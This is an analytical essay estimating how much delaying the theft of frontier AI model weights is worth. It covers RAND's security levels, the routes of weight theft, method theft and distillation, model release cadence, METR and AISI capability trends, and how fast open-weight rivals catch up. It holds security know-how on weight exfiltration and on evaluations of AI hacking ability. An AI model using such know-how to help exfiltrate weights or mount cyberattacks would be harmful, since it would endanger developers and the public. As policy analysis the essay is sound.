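# How much a few months' delay in the theft of a frontier AI model is worth

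## What does it mean to delay a theft, and what is a lead?

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. A thief can copy the weights like any other file, and then needs only chips and some technical knowledge to run the model outside the developer's control. Theft matters most for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability in existence at a given date, whether or not they have been released. Rival states have good reason to want these models, and many security specialists doubt that AI companies can currently protect them from the most capable intelligence services. The companies may still be able to make a theft take longer. The value of a delay of some weeks or months depends on how soon newer models overtake the stolen one and how soon the rival would have built something as good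 without stealing.

### What a thief gets

Researchers at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about protecting AI models. They concentrated on the weights because these are the product of all the expensive work of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to find the computing power, data and methods needed to reproduce the model.

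According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure it had before training began. Running the model cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is a weak barrier because it contains far less information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

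RAND does not list staff, presumably because the attackers it worries about most already have them. A thief needs people who can set up the software that spreads a file of several terabytes over many chips and keeps it running. A state whose own companies already run large models has such people, but a criminal gang may not. Chips are also a tighter limit than the half-cent figure suggests. A few conversations cost almost nothing, but a rival who wants to use the model on the scale its developer does needs computing power on that scale too.

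With those in hand, the thief has a copy of the model that the developer cannot monitor or recall. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, points out that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a company.

### Three ways to a rival's capability

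A rival that steals a competitor's weights gets one finished model. It can also steal the competitor's research methods, which help it train better models of its own. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said these methods are much harder to protect, since a secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

The difference in size matters for delay in particular. One of the defences on RAND's list is a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the limit is one megabyte per second and the weights fill two terabytes. Copying them out through that channel takes about 23 days, during which someone may notice. A page of code takes a fraction of a second. (RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits; some thought them very useful, others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.)

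Prosecutors have brought cases over methods and trade secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recorder in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Officials described this as an attempt to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

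Distillation, the remaining route, needs no break-in. The rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The accusation comes from a government with an interest in the matter, and a count of tokens does not show how much capability the companies gained. But Just Security traces the complaint back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data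 through OpenAI's developer interface.

Securing a model's weights does nothing to prevent distillation and little to stop engineers from sharing what they remember with a rival. Both help a rival catch up sooner, whether or not the weights are stolen.

### Whom a company can keep out

RAND's report also supplied the scale on which people in the field now grade the protection of weights. It has five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop:

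- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and attackers who try every door at random.
- SL2: most professional attackers who act opportunistically and make a moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

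In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". One difficulty is that a commercial model has to be online to earn money, while RAND's benchmark for SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND's researchers did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Their experts disagreed widely, with some thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody and others thinking no system could ever much hinder the top states.

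The companies do not publish their security levels, so estimating them is partly guesswork. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants to make SL5 available to American developers, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. That estimate is a year and a half old, and the companies may well have improved since. But Bengio and colleagues expect that securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would take years, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

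Even SL5, if a company reached it, would stop only "most" operations, and a state can try again. RAND points out that many attempts are more likely to succeed than one. Some invented figures show what this means for delay. If attackers have a 10% chance of success each month, the weights have about a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three months and about a 28% chance of surviving a year. The theft is more likely than not to have happened by the end of the seventh month. If better security halves the monthly chance to 5%, that point comes in the fourteenth month. The defence still fails eventually, but it delays the theft by about seven months.

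### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But one of Meta's language models leaked onto the internet in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND counts one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

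The nearest thing to a theft in the 2026 reporting happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers but is not a frontier developer. Intruders broke in twice in October. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said that the first breach had "impacted" some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", and that evidence linked a group of cybercriminals to it. "Impacted" leaves open whether the intruders copied the models. If they did, they took unfinished work from a hosting company, which falls short of a state stealing a frontier model.

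This record is less reassuring than it looks. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft may already have happened. A developer may learn the date of a theft only long afterwards, so it cannot simply infer from experience how long its defences have delayed one.

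### Release cadence, theft delay and catch-up lag

Month 0 is the day a developer completes a model. The theft delay, *d*, is the number of months from month 0 until an attacker obtains the weights. The catch-up lag, *r*, is the number of months from month 0 until the rival has an equally capable model without stealing those weights. The release cadence, *G*, is the number of months between generations, where a generation is a model clearly more capable than the last.

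The clock starts when the model is completed, not when it is released, because the weights are already exposed before release. RAND lists training, research and internal use among the settings in which a company has to protect them. Distillation and stolen methods both count towards *r*, since neither involves taking the weights. *r* also differs between attackers. For a criminal group that trains no models of its own, it runs until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. Bengio and colleagues put the best models with published weights less than a year behind the best closed ones.

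A theft is worth the early access it gives the rival. If the rival obtains the weights in month *d*, and would have reached the same level of capability in month *r* without any theft, the theft gives it *r* − *d* months of early access, or none if *d* is larger than *r*. If *r* is month 8, for example, a theft in month 2 gives the rival six months of early access, a theft in month 6 gives it two, and a theft in month 10 gives it none. So each month of delay removes one month of early access until month *r*, after which further delay removes nothing.

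Some of the stronger warnings about theft hold only if the attacker is far behind. *AI Security Priorities* warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but an attacker who is eight months behind can gain at most eight months from one stolen model, unless the model also speeds up the attacker's own research.

Delaying a theft by four months does not necessarily put the developer four months further ahead. Suppose a new generation arrives every four months (*G* = 4) and the rival matches each one eight months after its completion (*r* = 8). The developer completes model 3 in month 0. The attacker steals only that model, then loses access, and the stolen copy does not help the rival build its own models any faster. The table shows the best model on each side, numbered by generation.

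| Month | Developer | Rival, no theft | Rival, theft in month 2 | Rival, theft in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A lead is how far one side is ahead of the other. Here it is two generations at the start and again in month 8, in every column. The theft in month 2 eliminates the lead for two months and then halves it for four, while the theft in month 6 only halves it for two. Better security delays the theft by four months, which shortens the time the lead is reduced or gone but doesn't increase the lead itself. A theft delay can be much longer than a lead. If a developer keeps its weights safe for a year but rivals need only three months to match each model, the theft delay is twelve months and the lead is three.

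The same lead can also look different depending on the unit. In the example, it is eight months, or two generations. It can also be expressed as capability, using a measure such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete. If that measure doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months is a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. With a doubling time of four months, an eight-month lead is a fourfold advantage. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead is a sixteenfold advantage, so a rival that is still eight months behind has fallen much further behind in what its models can do.

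## How fast do new frontier models arrive, and how much better is each?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a clearly better model every four or five months. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete doubled at least as quickly. We can use these rates to convert a lead in months into a lead in model generations or in capability, but both rates depend a good deal on what we measure.

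### New generations and updates

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, is a better one. It combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. GPT-5 scored only three points more than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Despite the smaller change in version number, GPT-5.2 also improved on GPT-5 by three points, and its Pro version by five.

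Epoch AI gives a margin of error of about two or three points either way for recent models, so it is reasonable to call a model a new generation if it scores at least four points higher than the same company's last generation. The table applies that rule to releases since 2023.

| Company | New generations, with index score | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, Mar 2023 (126); o1-mini, Sep 2024 (137); o1, Dec 2024 (143); o3, Apr 2025 (147); GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 (155); GPT-5.5 Pro, Apr 2026 (162); GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 (166) | 18, 3, 4, 8, 4, 5 |
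| Anthropic | Claude 2, Jul 2023 (120); Claude 3 Opus, Feb 2024 (127); Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version, Oct 2024 (134); Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 (142); Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 (147); Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 (155); Claude Fable 5, Jun 2026 (162) | 8, 8, 4, 7, 4, 4 |
| Google | PaLM 2, May 2023 (115); Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 (127); Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version, Sep 2024 (133); Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 (145); Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 (153) | 12, 4, 6, 8 |

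At OpenAI and Anthropic, all four gaps between model generations that ended in 2026 lasted four or five months. That is shorter than the commonly cited range of six to eighteen months, which was about right for much of 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI took eighteen months to get clearly past GPT-4. Google still fits that range. It took ten or eleven months to go from Gemini 3 Pro to the first Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026.

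A stricter rule would give a longer gap between models, though not as long as eighteen months. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains four points in about three and a half months and seven points in six months. In eighteen months it would gain 21 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and OpenAI and Anthropic released several distinct generations of models between those two.

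Counting every release as a new generation, by contrast, gives too many. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Fable 5.1 at 164 points, only about two more than Fable 5, so it counts as an update. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models now top the index, so Fable 5.2 has roughly 166 points or more. The two updates in five months therefore added up to about one generation.

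Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, ending with Gemini 4 Neon, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The four probably include more than one version of the same model, since companies often sell several versions at different prices. On 9 July 2026, for example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, with scores from 156 to 161.

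The top-ranked model changes more often than any one company produces a new generation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year and that no model since had led for much more than three months. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen models topped the index, a new one every 53 days on average. The average gain was two points, which is within the margin of error. A company's best model can lose first place within weeks, but a clearly better one usually takes some months to arrive.

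### Measuring capability in hours of work

Points on an index have no natural meaning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures models' abilities in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, sets out how it gets the figure. It pays professionals to attempt software tasks, times them and averages the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer:

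ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *α* is the model's ability, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*, and it doubles every time ability rises by *β*. Steady improvement can therefore appear as exponential growth in METR's horizons and as a straight line in Epoch's index, which rests on a similar statistical model.

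GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 had one of about two and a quarter hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

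When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or from 3.6 months to 2.9, with no change in the models. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. This matters less for the value of a lead, which depends on the doubling time, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when one compares two models.

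A larger problem is that most of the tasks are software tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. METR warns that its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, and that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

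*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap alone would not change the value of a lead, because it could shrink both sides' horizons equally. The growth rate matters more, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the doubling time for ordinary, messy work is well above 3.6 months, and a lead of a few months is worth less in such work. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend.

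### The pace in cyberattacks

An attacker who steals a model may care more about hacking than about software in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and measures the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months according to its November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to its February 2026 estimate. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

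AISI's tests could hardly have settled the matter, because only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. For most of the tasks, AISI also relied on experts' estimates of how long a person would need instead of timing anyone. The trend up to February looks more reliable, since leaving out any single model only moves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method and found a somewhat slower doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

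Neither figure measures how well a model attacks a defended target. AISI also ran simulated attacks on small company networks, but nobody was defending them, and the attacker started inside the network.

### What a single score hides

Epoch's index covers a wider range of abilities than either measure of task length, but it averages over large differences between them. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but which company was ahead, and by how many months, depended on what the model was used for. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

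Epoch AI also found that the acceleration in progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on these fields, where they can train models by checking answers automatically. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. When Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

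### From months to capability

The table shows the capability factor, 2 to the power *L*/*T*, for three doubling times *T*: METR's latest estimate for software, AISI's February estimate for cyberattacks, and the older seven-month figure as a slow case.

| Lead | *T* = 3.6 months | *T* = 4.7 months | *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
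| 12 months | 10 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

At the fastest rate, when the leader's model has a horizon of 27 hours, a rival's model has a horizon of about 15 hours if it is three months behind and about 8.5 hours if it is six months behind. On Epoch's index, these leads equal 3.5 and 7 points. The three-month lead is barely larger than the margin of error on a single score, so outsiders may struggle to detect it.

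A horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, not how many tasks it can complete, so a factor of 1.8 does not mean 1.8 times the power or economic value. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A rival with a weaker model and plenty of chips can therefore still do an enormous amount of work, as long as it can cut that work into short pieces.

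Whether a longer time horizon matters also depends on the task. Suppose one model has a 27-hour horizon and another has a 15-hour horizon, a 1.8-fold lead. If an attack would take an expert 20 hours, the first model would succeed more often than not and the second would usually fail. If the attack would take an expert one hour, both models would probably succeed, and if it would take 500 hours, probably neither would.

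Equal percentage increases in time horizon are also not always equal improvements in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such measure has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that we can therefore say that one model is better than another but not by how much. That seems too strong for comparisons on a particular kind of task, where success rates have a definite meaning, but it is a good reason not to treat 2 to the power *L*/*T* as a measure of strategic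 advantage.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some direct evidence of how much one generation speeds up people's work. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of 2.2 in four months. The two numbers are fairly close, but the study was a pilot with a single task, and models are best at tasks with a clear score, as this one had.

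### Finished but not released

These are all release dates, but a model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch notes that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix software bugs before any public release. Fable 5, the next Anthropic model to set a public record on the index, followed in June. A thief inside Anthropic's systems that spring could have stolen a model that ordinary customers couldn't use.

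Reuters reported at the end of September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. For at least a month, OpenAI held the weights of a model it had judged unfit for release. A thief could have used that model anyway, but would also have got whatever faults the tests had found.

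The gap between completing a model and releasing it may now grow. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause has no fixed end, and Anthropic can still complete a model and use it internally.

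Progress inside AI companies may also be faster than their releases suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders don't normally see. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, though Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR stresses that much of it had several plausible readings.

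A rival that steals a model before its release gains the time remaining until release as well as the developer's lead measured from release. Suppose a developer completes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 3, and a rival matches it in month 11. Measured from release, the rival is eight months behind. If it steals the weights in month 1, it gets the model ten months before it would have matched it.

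A thief may not get the final version of a model, because developers keep improving it after they first have something worth testing. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A thief who had stolen the early version and then lost access would have missed that improvement.

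## How soon would rivals catch up without stealing?

The catch-up lag, *r*, limits what protecting a model's weights can achieve. If a Chinese company completes an equally good model six months after an American one, protecting the American model's weights from that company for six years is worth no more than protecting them for six months.

Outsiders can't observe *r* directly, because companies rarely say when they finished a model. As an approximation, researchers count the months from the release of a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, until somebody publishes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that does as well. This is the wait that matters to a criminal group. It also roughly indicates how far behind China is, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months, and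 much of the difference comes from how people measure.

### General ability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong new open-weight model comes out, so a figure means little without its date. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

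Epoch AI averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so that its result wouldn't depend on a single date, and found that open-weight models were four months behind on its index. But its test for catching up was lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher score outright would raise the lag to six months. The average gap was eight points, which the leading models take almost seven months to gain at their recent pace of 14 points a year. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to match an older leader than four months, which is about when Epoch AI can no longer clearly tell the two apart.

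Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate that the best open model trails the best closed one by 4.4 months. At the rate closed models improve in Mozilla's analysis, that lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results into a single score, using a statistical model similar to METR's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It scored 800 points, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4 Pro's. DeepSeek's own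 results, on benchmarks it had picked, suggested a lag of only two months.

A selection of CAISI's scores shows why the two estimates are so far apart.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
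| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On the first three benchmarks, which are public and well known, V4 Pro is close to the American models. It falls far behind on PortBench and on the semi-private puzzles, which CAISI included because developers could not have trained on them. One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests. Epoch AI also suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed models, so it warns that its own four-month figure may be too low. Another is that the easier tests can no longer separate good models from better ones. All three models score above 90% in mathematics, so a lag there is almost impossible to measure.

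Tests that developers haven't seen are the better guide to what a theft would be worth, because a thief wants a model for work that isn't on any benchmark. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them to make the lag look long. Its estimate of eight months is close to the historical average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14.

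### Hacking

A rival can be further behind, or less far behind, in the skill an attacker cares about than it is overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older closed models.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight need ten or more years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched a model five months older. AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then got stuck, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost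 seven months older.

AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated attack the weaker evidence because it has few networks on which to run such tests. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters because a state attacker's own hackers could take over when the model loses track.

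Other estimates fall within AISI's range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put open-weight models 5.7 months behind in the length of hacking tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index made up of security benchmarks. The leading open-weight model on that version in October was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

These lags are all behind closed models that somebody has already matched. A developer deciding how hard to protect a new model needs to know how long it will stay ahead, and past lags are a poor guide when the new model is unusually good. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

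Three months later, rivals hadn't caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's model, which was then about to become the strongest open-weight model. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also gave the models 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker liked, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so with none. On Raschka's general measure, however, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind.

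Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but on a defended network the failed attempts could reveal the attack.

GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that it could build complete, working attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had first seen in Mythos Preview about five months before. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that a competitor's free model is dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The ability spread faster than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected. In May he said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities,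 according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On that estimate, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between October 2026 and April 2027.

GLM-5.3 may not be a true equivalent, because Barry's figure of six to seven months suggests that it could do the same kind of thing but not equally well. The lag also depends heavily on the choice of test, and would be zero if measured only on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security problems. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed Western models on other security and coding tests.

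A developer could also hold back one skill, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of a model's training. The published weights would then make the developer look further behind in hacking than it was, and its government could presumably ask for a stronger version.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, at least for hacking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and models that act as agents. In each, a closed developer made an advance and pulled ahead, and others then worked out what it did and copied it. The paper found that open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model in each new era as in the one before. But three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks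 are used to represent each era.

Epoch AI's general index shows no such trend. The average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

Chips are the main reason to expect the lag to last. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Companies with few chips have to train smaller models and run fewer experiments. Even if they knew exactly how a new closed model worked on the day it came out, they would still need perhaps three months to train their own. The essay concludes that the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes the head of Zhipu as saying that it may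 be widening.

If Cloutier and colleagues are right about the cycle, *r* also differs from model to model. It would be longest for the first model with a new kind of ability, because rivals still have to discover how to build one, and shorter for the improvements that follow. So a month's delay in a theft is most likely to count in full for those first models.

### From a measured lag to *r*

These lags run from one public release to another, whereas *r* runs from the completion of the developer's model to the completion of the rival's. Let *ℓ* be the measured lag, *h* the months the developer held its model before releasing it, and *k* the months the rival held its own model before releasing it. Then

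*r* = *h* + *ℓ* − *k*

For Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, *ℓ* is 2.1 months. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before its release (*h* = 2), and Moonshot had finished its model one month before publishing the weights (*k* = 1), *r* would be 3.1 months for Moonshot. For a criminal group that has to wait for the weights, *k* is zero, so *r* would be 4.1 months. These values of *h* and *k* are guesses. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and this applies to both Anthropic and Moonshot.

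Part of *k* is publicly known. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Companies can hold a model for much longer than that before they announce it. Some Chinese models are never released as open weights, which is another reason open-weight releases can make China look further behind than it is.

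On the American side, unreleased models have the opposite effect. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. An open-weight model may match everything on sale while one of those companies has a better, unreleased model, which is the one a thief would want.

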